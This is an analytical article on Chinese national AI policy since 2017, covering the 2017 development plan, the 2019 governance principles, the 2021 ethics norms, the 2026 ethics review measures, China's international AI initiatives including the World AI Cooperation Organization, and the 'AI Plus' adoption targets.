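# China's national AI policy after 2017: from the governance principles to "AI Plus"

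## The 2017 plan, the 2019 principles and the 2021 ethics norms

China's national AI policy is the body of plans, principles and rules through which the Chinese state promotes artificial intelligence and tries to contain its risks. It took its present shape in July 2017, when the State Council, China's central government, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan"), which set goals up to 2030. An expert committee set up by the science ministry issued eight governance principles in 2019 and a set of ethics norms in 2021. Later documents extended the policy abroad, through the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of 2024, and to the whole economy, through the "AI Plus" Opinions of 2025. Regulators also wrote binding rules for particular uses of AI. The documents differ considerably in who has to obey them,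 and most are not laws.

### Who makes policy, and what rank a document has

Real political power in China lies with the Communist Party, which steers the state through its own commissions and committees. Within the state, as Sheehan describes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the State Council issues the major development plans, and the ministries and agencies below it write almost all the regulations. Four of these matter here:

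- The Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan and certainly led its execution.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding AI rules. It is also the office of a Party commission, which gives it a short line to the top.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) handles industrial uses of AI and many technical standards.
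- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, apparently became the coordinator of AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, though the government never announced that role.

*How Many Laws Are There in China?*, published by China Justice Observer, ranks Chinese law in four levels. The constitution is at the top, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. The third level consists mainly of the State Council's administrative regulations, and the fourth of local regulations and the rules of individual ministries. Notices, decisions and opinions are "regulatory documents" and normally fall outside this ranking. The Library of Congress (2014) explained that they should not have the force of law because the Law on Legislation does not govern how officials issue them. Binding ministerial rules tend to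 be called "provisions" or "measures", but a title alone does not settle whether a document is binding.

The State Council issued the 2017 plan through a notice. The plan directs ministries and local governments, which answer to the State Council, but sets no penalties for companies. The State Council issued AI Plus as "opinions", which work the same way. The 2019 principles and 2021 norms have even less authority because a committee of scholars wrote them, not a ministry.

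The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security from attack, so translators have to choose one or print both. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the governance principles, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, uses "safe/secure". Article 1 of the ethics norms promotes "safety and security" in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a copy in an online archive of AI policy. It promotes only "security" in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The choice matters because officials use the word for very different concerns. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years the CAC concentrated on what it calls "content security", meaning the political risk of what an algorithm spreads or a model writes.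 An *anquan* assessment may therefore test for faults, vulnerability to hackers or forbidden opinions, and only the context shows which.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council released the plan on 20 July 2017. Its main purpose is economic and strategic. The opening paragraph in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) includes the aim of building "China's first-mover advantage". The plan treats AI as an engine of growth, a field of international competition, and a tool for public service, national defence and social control. It sets goals in three steps.

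| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules, ethics and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethics norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations, ethics norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security |
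| 2030 | World-leading; China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, regulations, ethics norms and policies |

In the last column, some ethics norms come early, but a general system of law and the ability to assess AI security come only in 2025. The planners expected AI to be in wide use in factories, medicine, cities and defence by then, so the State Council was prepared to let AI be deployed before the means of checking it were in place.

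The plan also addresses risk, though as a secondary subject. An early passage lists disruption of employment, privacy violations, and effects on law, social stability and international relations. It commits the state to "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, a phrase that recurs in later documents. In more detailed supporting measures near the end, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing who is accountable for what an AI product does, early warning of security problems, and supervision of both the design and the application of algorithms. It also called for tougher discipline against data abuse, privacy violations and unethical conduct.

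That passage shows how officials ranked their worries in 2017. They wanted safety laws for self-driving cars and service robots soon, because such laws would lay a foundation for rapid application. They put employment first in the near term and treated social ethics as the long-term concern. The closest reference to machines escaping human purposes is "robot alienation", which the plan lists, without explanation, as a common problem for international study.

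### The eight principles of June 2019

The science ministry was largely responsible for carrying out the plan, and in 2019 it set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the "expert committee"). Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee, and its members came from universities and research institutes. On 17 June 2019 the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI", addressed to everyone involved in developing the technology.

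Most of the eight principles resemble those in other countries' lists. Under them, AI should serve human well-being and respect human rights (I, harmony and friendliness). Developers should remove bias from data and algorithms (II, fairness and justice). The benefits should reach poorer regions and disadvantaged people, without monopolies over data or platforms (III, inclusivity and sharing). People should be able to withdraw consent to the use of their data (IV, respect for privacy). Developers, users and beneficiaries should each have defined responsibilities (VI, shared responsibility). Countries should work towards common governance standards while respecting each other's practices (VII, open collaboration). The remaining two, V and VIII, contain most of what the committee said about safety.

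Principle V, "secure/safe and controllable", says AI systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" auditability, traceability and trustworthiness. Those responsible should also attend to *anquan*, make systems robust and hard to tamper with, and build up the capability to assess and manage security. The last of these repeats the 2017 plan's target for 2025. These are all matters of degree. A developer who made a system slightly more reliable each year would comply, however unreliable it remained, because the principle sets no level of risk at which anyone must hold a system back. The committee also described controllability as a property of the system, and did not require that any particular person be able to stop it.

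Principle VIII covers agile governance, which means adjusting rules continually as the technology changes. Most of it concerns "innovative and orderly" development, but the last sentence calls for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", so that AI always moves in a direction that benefits society. This goes beyond the 2017 plan because it ties risk to AI's growing capability and not only to its misuse or side effects. But the committee named no such risk, assigned the research to nobody and did not say what should follow from the findings.

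It is hard to tell how much the members had in mind. When the principles came out, Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, quoted Xue on privacy, deepfakes and AI safety, and another member, Li Renhan, as saying that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". A pledge for companies, drafted in the same period by the government-sponsored China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, was more explicit. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the draft, people must be able to take over a system promptly "to avoid the negative effects of loss of system control". The drafters may well have been thinking of a malfunctioning car or robot. Still, the idea that a person must be able to step in was already circulating in 2019, and the expert committee took it up two years later.

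### The ethics norms of September 2021

The expert committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence on 25 September 2021 to set out the 2019 principles in more detail. The text has 25 articles and applies to any person or organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. Under Article 25, it took effect on the day of publication, although AGORA lists it as "proposed".

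Article 3 contains six basic requirements: advance human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen accountability, and improve ethical literacy. Eighteen specific requirements follow, grouped by activity. Five concern management, by which the committee mainly meant government work (planning, lawmaking, setting standards, allocating resources and inspection). Four concern research and development, four concern supply (production, operation and sales), and five concern use, which includes buying.

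The human-control clause, the fourth basic requirement, goes well beyond principle V because it makes control a set of rights that people hold. People must have the right to accept or refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time, and to stop an AI system's operation at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. For the last right, AGORA's copy of the translation has "suspend" and CSET's has "terminate". A larger gap is that the clause gives all these rights to "humans" in general and does not settle who must shut a system down for everyone, or when. A patient can refuse an automated diagnosis, for example, but only the hospital or the manufacturer can shut the system down for all patients.

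Two articles of the 2021 ethics norms cover risks and emergencies. Article 8 calls for systematic risk monitoring and an effective early-warning mechanism. It is one of the management norms, so it applies mainly to officials. Article 17 applies to suppliers, who should prepare emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, respond to users' reports, and be ready to help the relevant bodies intervene.

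Part of the sixth basic requirement, on literacy, is to understand ethical issues objectively and "not underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks". The committee did not explain how to judge whether an estimate of risk is too low or too high, so companies and their critics could cite the line against each other with equal ease.

To illustrate the division by activity, suppose a company develops a program that checks chest scans for signs of lung cancer, a distributor sells it, and a hospital buys it for its radiologists.

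- The developer should use complete and accurate data (Article 11), make the program explainable and resistant to interference (Article 12), and check data and algorithm for bias (Article 13). If nearly all the training scans came from large city hospitals with new machines, this is where someone ought to notice.
- The seller must not sell a product that falls short of quality standards (Article 15). It should make clear that the product uses AI, state what the program can and cannot do, and offer a simple way to switch the AI off (Article 16). Article 17 adds the emergency and compensation plans.
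- The hospital should evaluate the program before using it (Article 18), learn its proper scope and respect people who do not want AI involved (Article 19), report any flaws it finds (Article 21), and see that staff have the skills to operate it and to respond in an emergency (Article 22).

Suppose all three ignore this. The developer trains the program on a narrow set of scans of adults, the seller doesn't disclose it, and the hospital uses the program on children and it misses tumours. None of them faces a penalty under the norms, which provide for no inspectors or fines. Article 23 makes the expert committee responsible for explaining the norms and guiding their implementation, and Article 24 invites other organisations to write more specific ones. Any sanction would have to come from other law, such as the rules of the health and medical-products regulators, which would apply whether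 or not the norms existed.

CSET made the same observation when it published its translation, correctly noting that the document does not say how the norms will be enforced and mentions no punishments. It is unclear how much this matters, because norms of this kind might have their effect by preparing for later, binding rules.

### Did the norms prepare binding rules?

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* summarises the CAC's three main sets of binding AI rules. The provisions on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what an app shows its user, came into force in 2022 and gave users the right to turn off personalised recommendations. The provisions on deep synthesis, which covers deepfakes and other generated or altered media, came into force in 2023 and require identity verification for users and labels on synthetic content. The interim measures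 on generative AI, also from 2023, govern services open to the Chinese public. They require lawful training data, safeguards against unlawful or discriminatory output, and channels for complaints. Research and development that the public cannot access is exempt.

The filing system connects all three. A provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and register with the CAC, and must do so before launch if the service is generative AI. The CAC enforces these requirements. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against, among other things, AI services that had failed to file.

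The ethics norms are unlikely to have led to any of this. The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, a month before the norms came out. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the worries behind the early rules to the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm threatened the Party's power to decide which stories people see, and to a wave of face-swap videos. It follows both concerns through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. The filing requirement is further evidence of this, because it is triggered by influence over opinion rather than danger to life. A program that reads scans inside a hospital would probably never enter the filing system.

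At the time, the two approaches looked more like rivals. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, called the science ministry's approach the lightest of three then competing, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan judged it out of step with an increasingly hands-on state and thought the CAC had the clear upper hand. Sheehan did find one sign of the ministry's influence in the CAC's three-year road map for governing algorithms, which mentioned ethics review committees inside companies, probably at the ministry's request.

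The case for the norms is much better on ethics review. In July 2021 the science ministry had called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees to judge ethical questions. In September 2023 the ministry and nine others issued trial measures on ethics review for science and technology in general. Going by the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)*, these covered experiments on people and animals as well as other work that might endanger health, the environment or public order. A draft specifically for AI followed in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summarises its purpose as confirming that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order.

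The final version of that draft, again issued on a trial basis, is dated 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The industry ministry announced the measures on 3 April on behalf of ten bodies, including the science ministry and the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full translation. Organisations must submit any AI research or development project that may pose ethical risks, for instance to health, dignity or public order, to their own ethics committee or an outside service centre. The reviewers have 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse it. They normally review approved projects again at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end them.

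Three kinds of development also need a second review by experts whom the authorities convene:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- systems able to influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake.

Projects already subject to the CAC's filing or similar approval may skip the second, expert review if that procedure covers ethics. The expert review should therefore matter most for systems that the CAC's rules do not apply to.

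Five of the six criteria that reviewers examine match basic requirements of the 2021 norms: well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and privacy. The sixth, transparency, takes the place of ethical literacy. Article 1 of the new measures cites as its basis the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, the 2022 Opinions on the ethics of science and technology, and the 2023 review measures. It does not name the 2021 norms, so the connection to them is in ideas and vocabulary. Legal 500 says the new measures were prompted by concern about the lack of enforcement and accountability in the earlier soft guidelines. CSET had made much the same observation five years earlier, and it has now become a reason for making law.

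The 2026 measures keep one part of the 2021 norms in a weaker form. The norms gave people a right to stop an AI system at any time. Under the measures, reviewers ask whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" the system's basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A committee can at least check these things before approving a project. The developer of the scan-reading program would now need an ethics review, and a version that made diagnoses largely on its own would probably need review by the experts as well. The seller and the hospital gain few new duties, because the measures concern research and development.

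Enforcement is still weak. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that the measures contain no penalties of their own, so violators can be punished only under other statutes, such as those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. A committee that the developer appoints and funds makes the first judgement on most projects. Implementation has also only begun. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), its tasks included helping organisations set up the committees that the measures already required. In late August, according to Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), a vice minister was still describing the reviews as something that the authorities were organising cities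 to carry out.

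## The Global AI Governance Initiative and the plans that followed it abroad, 2023 to 2026

While ministries at home were turning ethics norms into review procedures, the foreign ministry used much of the same vocabulary in proposals for other countries. On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the "Initiative") at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presents the Initiative alongside Xi's earlier initiatives on global development, security and civilisation.

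The US government had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips the day before the Initiative was released. The drafters are very unlikely to have been responding to those rules, but they already had cause for complaint because Washington had imposed its first round of chip controls a year earlier. Two weeks after the Initiative's release, the British government held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and invited China, as Geopolitechs noted in *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*. The Initiative had a wider audience and a much broader agenda than the summit, where a few dozen governments discussed the most capable models.

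No other government signed the Initiative. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's UN ambassador, Zhang (2023), asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, including the one on the Biological Weapons Convention. Circulating a document does not require a vote or create any obligations.

### The eleven proposals

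Safety takes up a fairly small part of the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023. Several proposals repeat the 2019 principles and 2021 norms: AI should serve people (proposal 1), respect privacy (6), avoid discrimination (7) and undergo ethics review (8). Proposal 10 encourages using AI to prevent AI risks. The newer material is mostly about relations between states.

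The Global AI Governance Initiative says that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". This is close to a foreign-policy version of the "content security" that the CAC enforces at home. On a broad reading, a foreign chatbot that criticises a government to its own citizens could count as interference.

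The Global AI Governance Initiative says that every country should have the same right to build and use AI, regardless of its size, strength or social system, and that developers should make the technology available on open-source terms. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The Initiative does not name the United States, but US chip controls are the obvious target.

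The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. It says all countries, "especially major countries", should take a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. It proposes no ban on any weapon and no rule about who must approve its use.

*Testing and human control.* The Initiative calls on governments to set up risk-based testing and apply "tiered and category-based management", meaning rules whose strictness depends on the type of AI use and its risk. It calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace.

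The Global AI Governance Initiative says that developing countries should have a greater say in AI governance, and that countries should decide by consensus while respecting each other's different policies. China supports discussions within the UN about establishing an international institution to govern AI.

The human-control clause is in the only sentence of the Initiative that names developers ("R&D entities") as the people who must act. The 2021 ethics norms gave people rights to refuse AI, withdraw from it and stop it, whereas the Initiative gives developers a duty to keep it under control. In one respect this is an improvement, because a developer can do far more than a user to make a system controllable. But the Initiative does not define control, and it omits the user's right to stop the system.

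Other proposals would affect developers indirectly, if governments turned them into law. The rest are left to states and contain no threshold, deadline or means of verification. If a company trains a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, its government should have a testing system, but nobody has set the level of risk at which a release must stop. The company should keep the model under human control, but it decides for itself whether it has done so, and other governments have no right to check.

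The Initiative is only two pages long, so it would be unfair to fault it much for lacking thresholds or inspections. The Bletchley declaration, which China also signed, had neither. It matters more whether the later documents added them.

### Open access and the problem of misuse

Keeping AI away from criminals conflicts with publishing it on open-source terms. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train away its refusals, and the developer can't take the weights back. This hardly matters for a translation model, but if a model could help someone design a pathogen, a release that makes it available to a health ministry in a poor country also makes it available to a terrorist group.

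One part of the Chinese reply is implicit in the Initiative, which describes only terrorists, extremists and criminals as misusers, not countries. On this view, the risk of misuse does not justify denying chips or models to a whole country, whose hospitals and universities also need them. Zeng Yi, director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, made a more positive case in the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All*. Zeng described open-source cooperation as the most transparent and direct way for advanced countries to help others close the gap, and counted safety as part of the capacity every country needs.

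The most direct answer came in July 2025, in the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan called for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources, according to the text in lcbackerblog's *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025). The term "non-sensitive" implies that some resources should stay closed, but the plan does not specify which ones or who decides. In practice, each developer or government would judge for itself, and one lenient judgement would be enough to make a dangerous model available everywhere. The plan is therefore a much stronger response to embargoes on countries than to misuse.

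### Two readings of its purpose

Many outside observers see the Initiative and its successors as a contest over who writes the rules. The title of Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reflects this view. The legal scholar who writes lcbackerblog argued that China's plans for cooperation among developing countries and between them and richer ones put China at the centre and leave no place for cooperation among rich countries.

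Chinese writers describe the same documents as a way of including countries that others have ignored. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, argues that AI governance should deliver global public goods and not become an instrument of containment or rivalry. The grievance also exists outside China. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, said that most countries had yet to gain access to AI or benefit from it.

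These readings are compatible, since offering people something they want is a common way to gain influence over them. They would conflict if the other countries wanted a rule that China disliked. The Initiative does not indicate what would happen then, because it creates no body that could adopt such a rule.

### Resolution 78/311 and the Capacity-Building Action Plan

China took the less contentious part of the Initiative to the UN first. In July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 78/311 on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the equipment, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, foreign minister Wang (2024) said the resolution had 143 co-sponsors. Correa's figure of "over 27" probably comes from the draft, before other countries joined.

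The resolution is not binding. According to Correa, it covers ethics, inclusion, skills and protection against misuse such as cyberattacks. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a milder version of the Initiative's complaint about barriers, and acknowledges both the benefits and the risks of open models. The United States supported it, and China had supported a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March, as Geopolitechs pointed out. Both resolutions were general enough for the two rivals to support, and China's UN ambassador called them complementary.

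Wang announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All on 25 September 2024, at a UN meeting that China hosted with Zambia. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended (*Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building*, 2024). The ministry's text of the plan, which Geopolitechs reproduces, sets five aims and lists ten actions by China. The table groups the actions under the aims by subject.

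| Aim | What China offers to do |
|---|---|
| Connect AI and digital infrastructure | 1. Build infrastructure and joint laboratories |
| Apply AI across industries ("AI Plus") | 2. Cooperate on models and on uses such as health, farming and manufacturing |
| | 3. Apply AI to green development, climate and biodiversity |
| | 4. Set up a cooperation platform and open-source communities |
| Improve AI literacy and train people | 5. Run short and medium-term training and share teaching resources |
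| | 6. Hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 |
| | 7. Promote public literacy and the digital rights of women and children |
| Improve data security and diversity | 8. Develop language and data resources and reduce discrimination |
| | 9. Improve data infrastructure and fair use of global data |
| Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable | 10. Share practice in testing, certification and regulation, and address risks jointly |

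The fifth aim and the tenth action are the main provisions on safety, though the fourth aim also covers privacy and data security. The fifth aim is more ambitious than the tenth action. It supports common risk assessment frameworks under the UN and joint risk assessment of AI research and applications. In the tenth action, China offers to exchange policies and technical practice with other governments, but the action does not provide for foreign experts to examine Chinese models before release.

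The ten workshops are the only promise with both a number and a deadline. Before the plan, China and the UN Secretariat had held a first workshop in Shanghai with participants from nearly 40 countries, and the ten new ones were to build on it. It is unclear whether China held all ten by the deadline.

There is better evidence of new institutions and individual projects. In July 2025 the organisers of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, whose tasks include capacity-building, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). The NDRC has published a casebook of foreign cooperation projects three years running. The 2026 edition contains ten projects, according to Wei and Yang's *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》发布* (2026). The NDRC chose the cases to display success, so they are evidence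 that China has done something, but not of how many countries gained a lasting ability to build or regulate AI.

### The 2025 Action Plan

The same conference issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, and Xinhua published the full text in *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan has thirteen points and is again a call to governments, companies and researchers, not an agreement between them. Most of the points concern growth: innovation, industry, computing power, data, energy, and the use of AI in public services.

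The tenth point, on safety, is more practical than anything in the Initiative. In the version on lcbackerblog, it combines tiered management and a system for testing risks with several newer ideas:

- sharing information about threats;
- preparing emergency responses;
- following secure development standards;
- tracing AI services, to prevent misuse.

The twelfth point adds platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations. A small country could then avoid testing every imported model itself, but it would depend on the quality of other countries' tests, and the drafters set no standard for them.

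The Initiative's most demanding sentence about safety required developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The 2024 and 2025 plans keep "controllability" as a general aim but omit that requirement, although Wang repeated the phrase in the speech that launched the 2024 plan. The omission does not necessarily mean that officials had stopped caring about human control. Capacity-building was the main subject of one plan and a large part of the other, and people who wanted computers and training may not have been the most receptive audience for concerns about losing control of AI.

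The eleventh point supported two UN bodies that governments had already agreed to in principle, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, observes that these UN processes cannot produce binding rules. By then China was also building its own organisation.

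### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day the Action Plan came out. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a response to developing countries' call to close the digital divide. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

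The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

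Neither the United States nor any EU member was among the July signatories. Many governments that came to Shanghai did not sign either. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Any state can join if the Council approves, but Magliveras doubts that places with their own AI law, such as the EU, will ever want to. He thinks the promoters had Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America in mind.

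WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and one of its stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively. According to Magliveras's account of the agreement, its functions are to match supply with demand among members, build capacity, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open source, and work with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions gives it power to inspect a laboratory or punish a member. A proposal in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) would give such a body authority to monitor compliance, drawing on the International Atomic Energy Agency's experience with inspections.

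Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce legally binding principles, but Chinese officials have done little to encourage that idea. In 2025 a foreign ministry official said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, Outlook Business reported. After the signing, officials presented WAICO as a platform for exchange that would place no unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Their three priorities were capacity-building, practical cooperation between industries, and support for the UN. Common rules seem to have become less urgent as the organisation came closer to being established.

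China has no veto in the organisation, so on paper its partners could outvote it. A Council of all members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 29 original signatories joined, the quorum would be 20, and if only 20 attended and all voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras's figure of 13 is just short of two-thirds.) These rules are some evidence for the more generous reading of China's purpose, but not much, because China devised and hosts the organisation, and few members are likely to start by voting against the country offering them computers and training.

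Money is another possible source of influence. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the UN's Universal Postal Union, but the Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, so long as it does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund a body that writes standards for its products. How much influence donors gain will depend largely on how strictly the Council applies that condition.

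The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so WAICO could start early but with only three members. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify and would now work to get the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

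WAICO is also not fully consistent with the Initiative. China had asked for discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI, and Wang had insisted that the UN be central. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promises to support UN processes, but it is an independent organisation. Founding it was much easier than getting every major power to agree to a UN regulator, but it left out the countries that design most of the world's advanced chips and many of its strongest models.

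### The two plans of July 2026

On 17 July, the day after the signing, Chinese ministries released two further plans at the Shanghai conference. The NDRC and other departments issued one of them, the Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives: data, computing power, open source, industrial uses, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and "AI for Good". The plan extends cooperation abroad under AI Plus, the domestic programme that the NDRC also coordinates. As in 2024, safety is one part of a plan mostly about spreading the technology.

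The other plan, on international AI ethics governance, came out under the guidance of the industry ministry, which had announced China's new ethics review measures in April. It covers ethics throughout an AI system's life, tiered control of risks and agile governance. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that governments are to act "in light of their national conditions". This wording lets each government decide how strict to be.

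Zhou and Yang (2026) report in *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* that the ministry next plans to help developing countries build up ethics governance and to encourage developers to share tools for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and correcting bias. Sharing such tools is probably the easiest kind of openness to defend. For example, a hospital could use a published bias test to check an imported diagnostic program, and the test would be of little use to a criminal.

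## The "AI Plus" Opinions of 2025 and their execution

AI Plus, which the NDRC was promoting abroad by July 2026, is mainly a domestic programme. The premier's annual report to the legislature first included the phrase in March 2024, according to China Media Group, the state broadcaster. The name copies "Internet Plus", a 2015 strategy in which AI was only the eleventh sub-item, as Geopolitechs pointed out in *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*. Internet Plus mostly connected people to existing services, such as taxis and restaurants, whereas under AI Plus software is meant to do some of the work itself.

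The State Council set out the detailed orders in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) (the "AI Plus Opinions"), dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later. Like the 2017 plan, the Opinions direct ministries and provincial governments, but the funding, public purchasing, standards and sector plans that follow also affect companies.

### The 70% target

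The State Council wants AI integrated with six fields by 2027. It also wants new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to reach a penetration rate above 70% by then. By 2030, the rate should pass 90% and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and smart society, but the State Council set no figure for this goal.

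The State Council never specified what the 70% is a share of, or what counts as an agent. The Chinese text, in a copy from the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, adds 等 ("and so on") after "agents", so the list of products is also open-ended. Geopolitechs took the target to mean over 70% of people in China. USSC, an Australian research centre, read it as adoption across key sectors and noted the lack of guidance on how to measure it.

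Officials have counted people before. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put users of generative AI at about 250 million at the end of 2024, or one person in every 5.6. By June 2026 the number had passed 700 million, according to figures from the China Internet Network Information Center in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The population is about 1.41 billion, which follows from dividing GDP for 2025 (140.19 trillion yuan) by GDP per head (99,665 yuan), both in the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). Two definitions of a user then give very different results:

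- If everyone who uses generative AI counts, the rate is 700 million ÷ 1.41 billion, or about 50%.
- If a user's main activity has to go beyond asking questions, the rate is about 12%. The Center found that roughly 76% mainly use AI for questions and answers, which leaves 24% of 700 million, or 168 million people.

The stricter definition is reasonable because a program that only answers questions does little on anyone's behalf. Zhu Min, vice-president of a research institute under the industry ministry, described agent software as able to perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute on its own, according to National Business Daily's *软件产业迎利好！* (2026). Still, the 12% is only a rough figure, because some people who mostly ask questions also use agents, and many of the others just edit pictures or summarise meetings.

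China could meet the target under the loose definition. It added 98 million users in the first half of 2026, and another eighteen months at that pace would bring the total to about 994 million, just over 70% of the population, by the end of 2027. Under the strict definition, the number of users would have to grow almost sixfold in the same period.

Devices raise a similar problem. According to CCID Research Institute, the industry ministry and other bodies launched national standards in 2026 that define and grade the intelligence of AI devices and explain how to test it. These could settle what counts as a smart device, but not whether to measure adoption as a share of devices sold or of devices in use. If every phone sold from January 2026 were an AI phone and people replaced their phones evenly over four years, AI phones would make up all sales but only half the phones in use by the end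 of 2027.

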